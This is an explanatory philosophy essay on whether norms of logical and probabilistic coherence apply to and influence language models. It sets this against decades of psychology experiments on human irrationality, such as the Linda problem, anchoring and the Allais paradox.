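# Whether norms of rationality are effective in language models, and how the question differs from the study of human irrationality

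## When a norm of rationality applies, when it is met, and when it is effective

A norm of rationality is a requirement on how a thinker's beliefs, intentions or choices fit together or respond to evidence. One example is "Do not believe both a claim and its negation." People often break such norms, and psychologists have methods for studying how. Yet the norms still seem to influence human thinking, since a person who notices that two of her beliefs conflict tends to feel that she must give one of them up. In a 2024 paper, revised in November 2025, Thomas Hofweber and colleagues ask whether norms of rationality have any comparable effect in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They argue that the effect is harder to test for in a model than in a person, because a model also learns to reproduce text that contradicts itself.

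Imagine two language models, A and B, that answer the same 500 pairs of questions. Each pair has one question about a claim and one about its negation, and each model contradicts itself on ten pairs. A's developers trained it on text with hardly any contradictions, and A reproduces what was there. B's developers used ordinary text. If B simply reproduced that text, it would contradict itself on a hundred pairs, but something in B removes ninety of those contradictions. A and B therefore score the same on a test of consistency, but the norm against contradiction is effective only in B, meaning that B's answers conform to the norm more than they would if the norm had no influence.

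Whether a norm applies to a system, whether the system meets it, and whether the norm makes a difference are separate questions. Whether it applies depends on what the system ought to do, which cannot be settled by counting the system's answers. Whether the system meets the norm can be determined by counting how many of those answers comply. The norm is effective if it helps explain why that count comes out as it does, and it can be effective even when the system does not meet it. For example, a careless bookkeeper breaks the rule that his columns must balance, but he would break it far more often if he did not care whether they did.

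### How a language model learns

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives higher probability to the tokens that come next in that text.

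Suppose that in the training text, the words "The capital of Australia is" are followed by "Canberra" nine times out of ten and by "Sydney" the other time. The model gets the best pretraining score if it gives the two cities probabilities of about 0.9 and 0.1. If the proportions were reversed, it would score best by favouring Sydney. Which city is actually the capital affects the score only through what people have written.

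Fine-tuning is further training that changes how a pretrained model answers. In one common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and training then makes the highly rated kinds of answer more probable. Developers can also fine-tune a model on a smaller set of texts picked for a quality such as truth.

### Coherence, and what it is to be irrational

The norms at issue here are mostly coherence norms, which concern how beliefs held at one time must fit together. Other norms of rationality concern how to respond to evidence, and philosophers dispute whether coherence norms follow from those or are independent of them. Logical coherence applies to outright beliefs. For example, a thinker ought not to believe both that the shop is open and that it is not. Probabilistic coherence applies to credences, which measure the strength of a belief from 0 to 1.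 Probabilism is the view that credences ought to obey the axioms of probability.

Joyce (1998) sets out three axioms in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*. A claim that must be true, such as "it will rain or it will not", gets credence 1. No credence is below 0. If a claim divides into several incompatible possibilities, the credence in the claim equals the sum of the credences in the possibilities. It follows that a person's credences in a claim and its negation must add up to 1.

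A credence differs from a belief about a probability, though the two are easily confused. Someone who knows that a coin is fair has a credence close to 1 that the chance of heads is one half, and a credence of 0.5 that the coin will land heads. A language model's next-token probabilities differ from both because they attach to tokens rather than claims, and converting them into credences requires a separate method.

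A system that meets the norms of rationality that apply to it is rational, at least in that respect, and one that fails to meet them is irrational. A clock is arational because no norm of rationality applies to it, so it cannot break one. Other standards still apply, and a clock that loses ten minutes a day is a bad clock even though it doesn't decide to keep time. In the same way, a pretrained model that predicts text badly is a bad predictor of text. Whether it is also irrational depends on whether anything in it is subject to a standard besides predicting text well.

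### From truth to coherence

Hofweber and colleagues think the answer is generally no for pretrained models and yes for some other models. Their argument depends on what a belief is. The standard of correctness for a belief is truth, so a false belief is defective as a belief, even if it is comforting or useful. Wishes and suppositions made for the sake of argument don't have this standard.

Joyce lists three ways philosophers explain this standard. It may be an intellectual obligation that binds every believer, part of what makes an attitude a belief, or a feature of how people evaluate one another's opinions. He needs only the standard itself, so he stays neutral about its source. The choice matters more for language models. If being subject to a standard of truth is part of what makes a state a belief, then a pretrained model whose internal states are not subject to one has no beliefs,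 rather than defective ones.

Hofweber and colleagues reach this verdict. They grant for the sake of argument that a pretrained model's internal states can represent the world. But pretraining gives those states only the function of helping to predict text, and a state that represents Sydney as Australia's capital serves that function well if the text mostly says so. The states become candidates for belief when something gives them the further function of being true. Fine-tuning for truthfulness may do this. Perception may also do it, if a camera feeds images to the model and its internal states come to depend on what is in front of the camera. Training on pictures is not enough, because a model trained on comic books can process images without being connected by them to its surroundings. A third way is to pretrain a model only on text that developers have selected because it is true. The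 selection has to be deliberate, because training on text that merely happens to be true still gives the states only the function of helping to predict text.

The norm of logical coherence applies to any system with states that are supposed to be true, such as beliefs, because breaking it guarantees that at least one of those states is false. A claim and its negation cannot both be true, so anyone who believes both must have a false belief, whatever the world is like.

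The argument for giving something up needs an extra premise, that avoiding falsehood matters at least as much as having truths. Believing both a claim and its negation guarantees one false belief, but also one true one, so a thinker who gave up both would lose the truth along with the error. Joyce remarks that the norm of truth does not settle how to weigh avoiding error against having truths, and that those who worry most about error will weigh them differently from those who prize bold conjecture. Most people would probably accept the weighting that the argument needs. For a language model, though, it is not obvious who sets the weighting, apart from the developers who decide how heavily to penalise a wrong answer compared with a refusal to answer.

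A more serious doubt concerns the human raters. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters reward the answers they believe to be true, and nobody compares the answers with the facts directly. Hofweber and colleagues raise this objection themselves and observe that a camera has a similar limitation, because it records only how things appear. They add that philosophers have long asked whether human perception gives people access to the truth or only to appearances. If humans can have beliefs despite imperfect access to the truth, it is hard to see why the same limitation should prevent a model from having them.

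The comparison helps only up to a point, because where a rater holds a false belief, training rewards the false answer and penalises the true one. The model's states could be said to have either of two functions, being true or agreeing with the raters, and where these differ, the rewards fit the second better. Someone who thinks that a thing gets its function from its makers' purpose can reply that the developers wanted truth and used raters as a means to it. That reply will not satisfy someone who thinks that function comes from what the training in fact reinforced. The dispute is about more than the word "belief", because the argument for coherence depends on it. Truths never contradict one another, but the opinions of several hundred raters do, so there would be no reason for a model whose function was to agree with each rater in turn to be consistent.

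Hofweber and colleagues say that it remains unclear exactly what gives a state truth as its standard, and that fine-tuned models "might well have beliefs". In their conclusion, they count reinforcement learning from human feedback among the kinds of training that do bring a model under coherence norms, which is a firmer claim than their discussion of the raters supports. There is better support for the conditional claim that coherence norms apply to a model if training makes truth the standard for its states.

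These norms also apply regardless of how the model came to be in its present state. If an engineer alters one of a model's beliefs, the model hasn't reasoned its way to the change, but its resulting beliefs still ought to fit together. Hofweber and colleagues do not extend the claim to norms about how to revise beliefs in light of evidence, because they think it is unclear what would count as evidence for present language models.

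### Why incoherent credences are worse whatever the facts

For credences, the argument from truth to coherence is mathematical. An outright belief is either right or wrong, but Joyce holds that a credence can be more or less accurate, depending on how close it is to 1 if the claim is true or to 0 if the claim is false. A thinker who cares about truth should want their credences to be accurate in this sense.

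One way to measure the distance is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging forecasts such as "a 30% chance of rain". For each claim, take the difference between the credence and the truth value (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false), square it, and add up the squares. A lower score is better. Suppose that a thinker has credence 0.7 in a claim *p* and 0.5 in not-*p*. The two add up to 1.2, so they are incoherent. There are two ways the facts could turn out:

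- If *p* is true, the score is (1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.5)² = 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34.
- If *p* is false, it is (0 − 0.7)² + (1 − 0.5)² = 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74.

Now take 0.1 away from each credence, which leaves 0.6 and 0.4. These add up to 1.

- If *p* is true, the score is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32.
- If *p* is false, it is 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72.

The coherent pair does better by 0.02 either way. The thinker does not need to know whether *p* is true to see that 0.7 and 0.5 are a poor choice. Nor is there anything special about these numbers. If the credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1 + *d*, then taking *d*/2 from each lowers the score by *d*²/2 whether the claim is true or false. In the example *d* is 0.2, which gives the 0.02. The same rule covers credences that add up to too little. Joyce's own example is a pair of 0.6 and 0.2, which loses to 0.7 and 0.3. (He averages the squares where Hofweber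 and colleagues add them. This halves the scores for a pair of claims and leaves their order as it was.)

The argument is persuasive because of its form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* describes it as an appeal to dominance: a state of belief is at fault if some other state would do better however the world turns out. The Dutch book argument, an older defence of probabilism, has a similar form but measures the loss in money. It shows that a person with incoherent credences will accept bets on which she is bound to do worse than she could. Joyce wanted a defence that did not depend on anyone wanting money. His version is therefore the natural choice for a language model, which has nothing to bet, and Hofweber and colleagues use it.

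The dominance argument must also show that coherent credences are not dominated, since otherwise dominance would not count against incoherent ones in particular. Under the Brier score, coherent credences are not dominated. If someone has credences of 0.6 in a claim and 0.4 in its negation, she can average the two possible scores, weighted by her own credences, and no other pair of numbers gives her a lower average. A pair that did better whether the claim was true or false would give her a lower average, so no such pair exists.

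The result depends on how one measures accuracy. Suppose that exactly one of three claims is true, and that one adds up the absolute differences instead of their squares. Credences of one third in each claim are coherent and score 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3, or about 1.33. Credences of 0 in all three are incoherent but score 1, which is better, whichever claim is true. Even changing the exponent from 2 to 2.01 has some effect, since the best equal credences for the three claims are then about 0.335 each, which add up to slightly more than 1.

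Joyce laid down six conditions that any reasonable measure of inaccuracy should satisfy, rather than simply assuming the Brier score. He proved that incoherent credences are dominated under every measure that meets these conditions. Some of the conditions are hard to dispute, for instance that moving one credence closer to the truth, with the rest unchanged, must reduce inaccuracy. The contentious ones concern compromises between two equally inaccurate sets of credences. One requires the halfway point to be less inaccurate than either set, which rules out measuring inaccuracy by plain differences. Another requires a compromise that leans towards one set to be exactly as accurate as the mirror-image compromise that leans towards the other.

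Even if we grant the conditions, the argument does not show that coherent credences are accurate. If *p* is true, credences of 0.1 in *p* and 0.9 in not-*p* are coherent but score 1.62, far worse than the 0.34 scored by the incoherent credences. The argument shows only that an incoherent thinker could have avoided some inaccuracy without learning anything new.

The argument also assumes that accuracy is the goal. Hofweber and colleagues therefore apply it to models fine-tuned for truthfulness but not to models that have only been pretrained. If the training text is incoherent enough, a pretrained model that leans towards "yes" both when asked whether *p* and when asked whether not-*p* may be predicting that text correctly.

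### What "effective" could mean

Suppose that coherence norms do apply to some models. Hofweber and colleagues then ask whether the norms are effective in those models, but they don't define "effective". The weakest reading is conformity, meaning that the model's answers mostly satisfy the norm. Conformity is the easiest to measure but the least informative. Model A, which only copies its consistent text, conforms as well as model B does, and a model that answered "I cannot say" to every question would never contradict itself.

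On a stronger reading, a norm is effective only if it makes the model's answers conform to it more than they otherwise would. Hofweber and colleagues suggest this reading when they write that human beings are often irrational but that the norms "often push us in the right direction", since a push changes what would otherwise have happened. Measuring this influence requires an estimate of how the model would have answered without it. The obvious candidate is a data-only baseline, the score that the model would get if it merely reproduced the frequencies in its training text. The table uses invented figures to show how the verdicts can differ. It assumes that the norm applies to all four models, and the counts are out of 500 pairs of questions.

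| Model | Contradictory pairs if it only reproduced its text | Contradictory pairs in its answers | Norm met? | Norm effective? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, trained on consistent text | 10 | 10 | Nearly | No |
| B, trained on ordinary text | 100 | 10 | Nearly | Yes |
| C, trained on very inconsistent text | 300 | 200 | No | Yes |
| D, trained on ordinary text | 100 | 100 | No | No |

Although model C has the worst record of the four, the norm is effective in it and not in model A.

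A fall in the number of contradictions is still not enough to show that a norm of rationality is effective. A developer could produce one by training a model to decline any question that contains the word "not". The answers would then conform to the norm better than the text does, but nobody would say that the norm had caused the improvement. The norm is effective only if the influence on the answers tracks contradiction itself, across different subjects and wordings. A good experiment therefore has to rule out other explanations of the fall.

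On the most demanding reading, which is guidance, a norm is effective only if the system conforms because it has some grasp of what the norm requires. Philosophers often draw this distinction for people. *Human and nonhuman norms*, a paper on the psychology of norms in people and other animals, reports that many accounts separate following a rule from merely acting in accordance with it, and that on these accounts only creatures that in some way represent the rule can follow it. It adds that what this means in practice is not always clear. The representation can be tacit, as when people keep a certain distance from strangers without ever having put the rule into words.

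Some philosophers require more than that. Christine Korsgaard holds that to act for a reason, a person must recognise the consideration as a reason and be moved by that recognition. But recognising a reason seems to be something a person can do well or badly, in response to further reasons. If every such response needed its own act of recognition, nobody could ever begin. A weaker account avoids this regress by counting a standing sensitivity to the norm as guidance, even when the person has no thought about the norm.

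Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss have argued that the norm of truth, at least, cannot guide anyone. To apply the rule "believe *p* only if *p* is true", a person must first settle whether *p* is true, and by then she has already formed the belief. Coherence norms seem to escape this objection. A person can notice that she believes both *p* and not-*p*, and see that something has to change, without knowing which is false. So if any norms of rationality guide people, coherence norms are good candidates.

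There is a case between merely conforming to a rule and grasping it, and it fits language models rather well. In a 1974 passage reproduced in the blog post *Sellars on Following a Rule*, Wilfrid Sellars described behaviour that shows a pattern nobody intends. The pattern appears because the tendency to conform to it "has been selectively reinforced" and the tendency to depart from it has died out. Sellars was writing about language learning, but fine-tuning that rewards consistent answers would fit his description almost exactly. The consistency of a model trained this way would be no accident, because training would have selected for consistency itself. Yet this history alone would not show that the model grasped any norm.

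A model without such a grasp could still be subject to coherence norms. Hughes argues in *Epistemology Without Guidance* that we should not choose between theories of what thinkers ought to believe by asking whether a norm can give a thinker usable guidance. If he is right, the success of the accuracy argument does not depend on whether a person or a model could use its conclusion as advice.

The experiments on language models mostly test counterfactual influence. An experimenter can make the training text more or less consistent, or add or remove a stage of fine-tuning, and then count contradictions. If the number falls from a hundred to ten while the training text stays the same, something other than the text is responsible. But the same fall could occur in a model that represents contradiction as a fault and in one that was only rewarded for individual consistent answers.

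## How experiments on people reveal both irrationality and the influence of norms

People with different information can reasonably disagree about how likely an event such as rain is, so one surprising answer is weak evidence of irrationality. Psychologists therefore test whether a person's answers are consistent with one another, and whether they change in response to something irrelevant to the question. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began the best-known programme of such tests around 1970. They used "heuristics" to mean mental shortcuts for judging probabilities and quantities, and "biases" to mean the systematic errors that result.

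### Inferring a shortcut from its errors

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) compares judging a probability with judging a distance. People treat blur as a sign of distance. This usually works, because the farther objects in a scene look less sharp, but it makes people overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them in clear air. Someone who knew nothing about vision could infer from these errors that people rely on blur.

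Researchers test for a shortcut in judgments of probability by picking a norm and building a problem in which the norm and the suspected shortcut lead to different answers. They then change one feature of the problem for half of the subjects. If the feature should matter according to the norm but the answers stay the same, or if it should not matter but the answers change, the subjects are probably using the shortcut.

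In one experiment of this kind, subjects read short personality sketches, which they believed were drawn at random from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers, and judged how likely each person was to be an engineer. Half of the subjects were told that the group contained 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other half were told the reverse. The experiment tested whether subjects used a shortcut called representativeness, here judging the probability by how closely the sketch resembles a typical engineer. The probability also depends on the mix of professions, which does not affect resemblance. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a given sketch describes an engineer should be (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4, times as high for subjects told there were 70 engineers as for those told there were 30. Both halves gave essentially the same answers.

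Both groups put the probability at 0.5 even for a sketch that contained no clue to the man's profession. Yet with no sketch, the subjects answered 0.7 and 0.3, as the mix required. So they knew how to use the proportions but stopped using them once they had a description, even an uninformative one. The norm influenced their answers to one question but had no visible influence on a very similar one.

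### The wheel of fortune

Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to stay close to the number a person starts from. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to estimate percentages, such as the share of African countries in the United Nations. Before each estimate, the researchers spun a wheel of fortune in front of the subjects to get a number between 0 and 100. The subjects said whether the true figure was higher or lower than that number and then gave their own estimate. For the United Nations question, the median estimate was 25 among people who started from 10 and 45 among people who started from 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

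The norm here is that people should not treat a random number as evidence about the United Nations. This norm concerns how beliefs respond to evidence, not whether they are coherent, so no single subject's answers reveal a violation. Someone who says 45% may have coherent beliefs. The error appears only when the groups are compared, and that comparison doesn't require knowing the true percentage. Ignorance alone cannot explain the result, because it would make the estimates vary but would not make them rise with the number on the wheel.

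Spinning the wheel in plain view made it less likely that the subjects took the number as a hint, which they might otherwise have done because people do not usually ask "Is it more than 65?" without a reason. In another experiment, nobody supplied a number that could be taken as a hint. Two groups of high school students had five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The first group's median estimate was 2,250 and the second's was 512, while the correct answer is 40,320. Presumably the students multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted too little.

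Anchoring has replicated well. In 2014, Klein and colleagues found it again in 36 samples of participants, who estimated other quantities such as the height of Mount Everest.

### Linda the bank teller

The most disputed experiment in the programme concerns coherence. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a fictional woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She majored in philosophy, cared about discrimination and social justice as a student, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked people whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement.

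The norm is the conjunction rule, which says that the probability that two things are both true cannot exceed the probability that one of them is. It follows from the axioms of probability. The credence that Linda is a bank teller equals the credence that she is a feminist bank teller plus the credence that she is a bank teller but not a feminist. Credences cannot be negative, so the credence that she is a bank teller must be at least as high as the credence that she is a feminist bank teller.

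Tversky and Kahneman measured the suspected shortcut separately. They asked 88 students how closely Linda resembled the typical member of various groups, and 85% put feminists first, feminist bank tellers next and bank tellers last. Other subjects ranked eight statements, including these three, by probability, and between 85% and 90% put "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller". The average rankings by probability and by resemblance correlated at 0.98. When the researchers left out the description and said only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone obeyed the rule, so the description was responsible for the error.

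Subjects might not have noticed that one statement in the long list included the other. Tversky and Kahneman therefore made the relation plainer, in what they call "a series of increasingly desperate manipulations". The table gives the results, along with those for a second problem, in which subjects estimated how many men in a British Columbia health survey had had a heart attack, and how many were over 55 and had had one.

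| Problem and version | Subjects | Broke the conjunction rule |
|---|---|---|
| Linda: choose the more probable of the two statements | 142 | 85% |
| Linda: rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 119 | 82% |
| Linda: "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 | 57% |
| Linda: choose which statement to bet on, for an imagined $10 | 60 | 56% |
| Linda: ratings by graduate students with several statistics courses | 64 | 36% |
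| Health survey: estimate percentages | 147 | 65% |
| Health survey: first estimate the percentage over 55 | 159 | 31% |
| Health survey: estimate how many out of 100 men | 117 | 25% |
| Health survey: out of 100 men, and first estimate the number over 55 | 360 | 11% |

Writers sometimes confuse the results of the health survey problem with those of the Linda problem. Asking about 100 men greatly reduced errors in the health survey problem, but errors in the Linda problem were much harder to reduce. Tversky and Kahneman designed the problems to produce errors, so the error rates don't show how often people break the conjunction rule in daily life.

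### Other explanations of an error

An answer that breaks a norm may have an explanation other than irrationality. In 2000 Keith Stanovich and Richard West described four. The person may have made a momentary mistake, may lack the mental capacity that the norm requires, may be right to follow a different norm from the experimenter's, or may have understood the question differently.

The idea of a slip comes from a comparison with language, where fluent speakers sometimes garble a sentence without having forgotten the grammar. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1981 that no experiment could show people's underlying competence in reasoning to be faulty, because the norms of reasoning rest on what ordinary people find right on reflection. Random slips, at least, do not fit the figures for Linda. If all 142 subjects had lost concentration and ticked a box at random, about half would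 have chosen the feminist bank teller, but 85% did. Stanovich and West also found two patterns that independent slips would not produce. People who made one kind of reasoning error tended to make others, and students with higher test scores made fewer errors on many problems.

Limited capacity excuses some errors better than others. No sensible norm requires a person to multiply eight numbers in five seconds, so the students' low estimates were not irrational in themselves. Tversky and Kahneman also grant that even a sophisticated judge would find it very difficult to check every belief against every more specific version of it. But a subject who sees the two statements about Linda side by side has to make only one comparison, which requires no calculation.

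Gerd Gigerenzer has been the main critic of the norm used in these experiments. On one long-standing view, probabilities are frequencies in a class of cases, so probability theory does not apply to a single person such as Linda. Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* follows the dispute from Gigerenzer's articles of 1991 and 1993 to the exchange of 1996. Tversky and Kahneman had already pointed out in 1983 that the conjunction rule also holds in several rival theories of uncertainty, so rejecting the standard one does not excuse the answer. Their health survey question also asks for percentages of a group of men, which are frequencies on anyone's view, yet 65% of the subjects still broke the rule. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the error arises only for single cases. But Gigerenzer is right that the format matters a great deal, since asking about 100 men lowered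 the figure to 25%.

The most lasting objection is that people read the question differently than the researchers intended. Ralph Hertwig and Gigerenzer argued in 1999 that "probable" has several everyday meanings, and a person who takes it to mean "plausible" may be answering sensibly. When people see "Linda is a bank teller" next to the other option, they might also infer that she is not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman had anticipated much of this. When subjects rated each statement on its own scale, they had little reason to read the shorter one as excluding feminism, yet 82% still rated the conjunction higher. In a parallel experiment, doctors ranked the symptoms a patient might have, and on average 91% of their rankings broke the conjunction rule. When the researchers asked 62 of these doctors whether they had taken a listed symptom to be the patient's only one, 60 said no.

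Tversky and Kahneman also considered that subjects might be giving the more informative answer, as people do in conversation. If a friend asks what Linda is up to, "She's a bank teller and active in the feminist movement" is a good guess, even though the shorter answer is safer. They replied that nobody tries to be informative when choosing a bet. This answers the objection for the 56% who made the worse bet, but it doesn't explain why that figure is nearly 30 points lower than the 85% for the plain question. Some of the 85% may have misread the word "probable", or thinking about winning and losing may have helped some people see that the shorter answer is safer.

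Another experiment avoided the words "probable" and "and". Students imagined or watched 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. They chose a sequence and could win $25 if it came up, and about half of them played for real money. One sequence was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same with an extra green at the front, which makes it look more typical of a mostly green die. The longer sequence cannot appear without the shorter one, so it is the worse bet. Yet 65% of those playing for money chose it, and so did 62% of the others. Misreading cannot explain this. However, few students seem to have noticed that one sequence contained the other, so they may have understood the question but missed the relation that made the rule apply.

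In 2001 Hertwig and Kahneman ran experiments together to test their remaining disagreements, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. They agreed on the tests beforehand and called this an adversarial collaboration. Hertwig expected the error to disappear if subjects estimated frequencies and the wording stopped them from reading "bank tellers and feminists" as everyone who was a bank teller or a feminist. The error persisted under some wordings but not others, and the two men continued to interpret it differently. Misreadings seem to inflate the error rate in the Linda problem without accounting for all of it.

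### The person's own verdict

A more direct way to tell a misunderstanding from a mistake is to explain the problem to people and ask whether they made a mistake. Tversky and Kahneman call an error a "fallacy" only if most people who make it would, after a suitable explanation, acknowledge it as a real error. These people would also agree that the error was in their thinking rather than in the wording, that they should have known better, and that they would probably have made it again in similar problems. Someone who had only misread the question would object that she knew the answer all along.

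The test helps show whether norms are effective, because it shows how people treat a norm they have just broken. When Tversky and Kahneman showed 24 doctors their own violations, none defended their answers, and most seemed surprised and dismayed. But one student who accepted the conjunction rule explained his answer about Linda by saying, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." And when 58 students chose between an argument based on the conjunction rule and one based on Linda's resemblance to a feminist, 65% preferred the argument from resemblance, but 76% of another group accepted the valid argument about the coloured die.

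Tversky and Kahneman conclude that untrained people generally endorse the conjunction rule in the abstract but do not treat it as decisive when a strong impression conflicts with it. They base this on interviews and class discussions and do not give counts. If they are right, a person can accept a norm even though it has little effect on a given answer.

### A weaker shortcut or a stronger norm

Errors can fall either because the conjunction rule has come to play a larger part in a person's thinking or because whatever was causing her errors has become weaker. The falling error rates in the table therefore suggest, but don't establish, that the rule has some influence.

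In one version of the health survey, 58% of subjects thought it more probable that a man, Mr F., was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. The link between age and heart disease makes the longer statement sound right. When the researchers gave the age to a different man, Mr G., the figure fell to 29%. This change removed the link but made the conjunction rule no easier to see, so the fall is not evidence about whether the rule influenced subjects.

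When the question is about 100 men, age and heart disease are just as closely linked, but a subject can picture the men and see that everyone in the smaller group also belongs to the larger one. The fall from 65% to 25% most likely happened because more people noticed that the rule applied and followed it. Kahneman, in *A Perspective on Judgment and Choice*, explains the occasional correction of intuitions in the same way. Rules vary in how easily they come to mind, and people can use a rule to correct an intuition only when the rule comes to mind.

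Dennis Lindley, a statistician, said that "inside every incoherent person there is a coherent one trying to get out." Tversky and Kahneman disagreed. They thought the same mental processes produce both good and bad judgments, with no orderly system of beliefs underneath. But they also held that a psychology that leaves out the appeal of the norms is incomplete.

### Arguing people into a norm

If a norm influences people, reading a good argument for it should change some of their answers. Most experiments that test this use the sure-thing principle, a norm for choices under risk that Leonard Savage defended in the 1950s. Under this principle, people should ignore any outcome that is the same whichever option they take. The economist Maurice Allais devised the usual test. Suppose someone draws one of 100 tickets, and you choose first between A and B and then between C and D.

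| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Tickets 12 to 100 make no difference between A and B, or between C and D. On the other tickets, A is the same as C and B is the same as D. So by Savage's principle, anyone who prefers A to B should prefer C to D. Many people choose A and D, since A guarantees them a million, while with C they will probably get nothing anyway. Allais thought these choices reasonable. When he put a problem of this kind to Savage in 1952, Savage made the inconsistent choices. He later changed his mind and wrote that he had "corrected an error". *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) opens with this remark.

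In 1974 Paul Slovic and Tversky tested whether other people would react as Savage did. Their subjects made the two choices, read an argument for the position they had not taken, and chose again. Violations remained the most common pattern. The study had only 29 subjects and no real money, but *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) cites a later experiment that reached the same result with 147 subjects and real payments. In that experiment, 60 people violated the principle before reading anything and 61 afterwards.

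Many people switched, but in nearly equal numbers each way, so the totals barely changed. Of the 60 who began by violating the principle, 32 obeyed it after reading the argument for it. Of the other 87, 33 began to violate it after reading Allais's argument against it. It is hard to say how much the reading contributed, because people often answer differently when they face the same choice twice, and the study had no group that chose again without reading an argument.

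Ignorance of the sure-thing principle cannot explain all of the violations, since 28 people stood by their choices after reading the argument against them, although some may not have understood it. Whether these people were irrational is a separate question, because philosophers and economists still dispute whether rationality requires following the principle. The number of people who accept it does not settle that dispute.

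### Endorsing a norm and breaking it

Nielsen and Rehbeck instead asked people which norms they wanted to follow before showing them any particular choice. Their 110 subjects, mostly students at Ohio State University, considered six rules for choosing between lotteries. According to transitivity, for example, someone who chooses A over B and B over C should choose A over C. According to another rule, independence of irrelevant alternatives, someone who picks A from A, B and C should also pick A when only A and B are available. With real money at stake, subjects could either have a rule determine their choice or make it themselves.

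People often agree with whatever an experimenter shows them, so Nielsen and Rehbeck mixed in the opposite of each rule. Under the opposite of transitivity, someone who chooses A over B and B over C must choose C over A. About 85% of subjects adopted each proper rule, and about 10% adopted each opposite.

The subjects then chose among lotteries that earlier researchers had used to provoke violations. They broke rules they had adopted 30% of the time and rules they had not adopted 24% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On this evidence, wanting to follow a norm did not make people more likely to follow it. But the comparison is weak, because few subjects declined a rule, and some of those who did may have agreed with it but wanted to choose for themselves.

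Finally, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed subjects every case in which their choices conflicted with a rule they had adopted. In each case, subjects could change the choice, drop the rule or leave both alone. The table gives the results for all the rules together and for some of them separately. It includes independence, which is closely related to Savage's principle and which they tested again online with 500 people. The rows do not quite add up to 100% because a few subjects made other changes.

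| Rule | Conflicts | Changed the choice to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| All six opposites | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

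The opposite rules serve as a baseline. Some people will change their choices to fit any rule they have ticked, however silly, and the 20% in the second row estimates how often this happens. The proper rules produced more than twice as many such changes. This is evidence of influence in the counterfactual sense, since the same procedure had a smaller effect when there was no good reason to follow the rule. The influence appeared only after someone had pointed out the conflict between the person's choices and the rule.

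Whether people treat violations as mistakes also depends on the rule. Online, people treated independence and its opposite almost identically, which gives no evidence that independence itself influenced them. Bayle and colleagues reproduced the original results from the original data, then analysed each rule separately. They found good evidence that people treat violations of irrelevant alternatives and transitivity as mistakes, but no good evidence for the other four rules. They also ran a new, preregistered experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people, which confirmed the main results with smaller effects.

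Bayle and colleagues suggest that the other rules are harder to apply, particularly those involving lotteries made up of other lotteries. If so, a subject may leave a violation uncorrected because she does not see it, even with an explanation on the screen. Or she may see it and not mind. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and tiredness may play a part too, since subjects left somewhat more conflicts unresolved towards the end. According to *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), only a handful of studies have tested whether people regard their violations as mistakes, some by asking about rules in the abstract and others by arguing about particular choices.

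### Teaching a norm

A researcher can also vary how well people know a norm and see whether their answers change. When rating the statements about Linda, 36% of the graduate students who had taken several statistics courses broke the conjunction rule, compared with 82% of students without statistical training. On the health survey, the figures were 28% for Stanford undergraduates who had taken statistics and 65% for untrained students. But the groups also differed in other ways, and the graduate students, who were at Berkeley and Stanford, may have been better at such problems before they studied statistics.

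Geoffrey Fong, David Krantz and Richard Nisbett dealt with this problem in 1986 by training some people and not others. They taught the law of large numbers, the principle that large samples are a better guide than small ones, and trained subjects used it more often in reasoning about everyday problems. In another experiment, callers phoned students on an introductory statistics course at home, some near the start of term and some near the end, and claimed to be conducting a survey about sports. Students called near the end gave statistical explanations more often. They did not know the survey was a test of their reasoning, so they had no reason to show off what they had learned. The law of large numbers concerns evidence rather than coherence, but the result shows that teaching a norm can change how people think outside the classroom.

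Training does not always prevent these errors. When the statements about Linda were in a list of eight, 85% of doctoral students in decision science broke the rule. They had taken several advanced courses but did no better than beginners. In his Nobel lecture, Kahneman recalls that his first paper with Tversky was about errors in the casual judgments of statistically sophisticated researchers. Tversky and Kahneman think that training helps people recognise when a rule should override their intuitions, but does not change the intuitions themselves. That would explain why training helped only when the relation between the statements was easy to see.

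### Why these inferences work for people

These experiments depend on assumptions about people that are usually safe. One is that a subject who gives a probability is trying to say how likely she thinks something is. Nobody has trained her to give the most common answer in the population, and in some of the experiments she earns more by being right. She may have other aims, such as being informative, and whether these put her under conflicting norms is a separate question. But researchers can often remove such an aim and see whether the error remains, as they did when they replaced a question with a bet.

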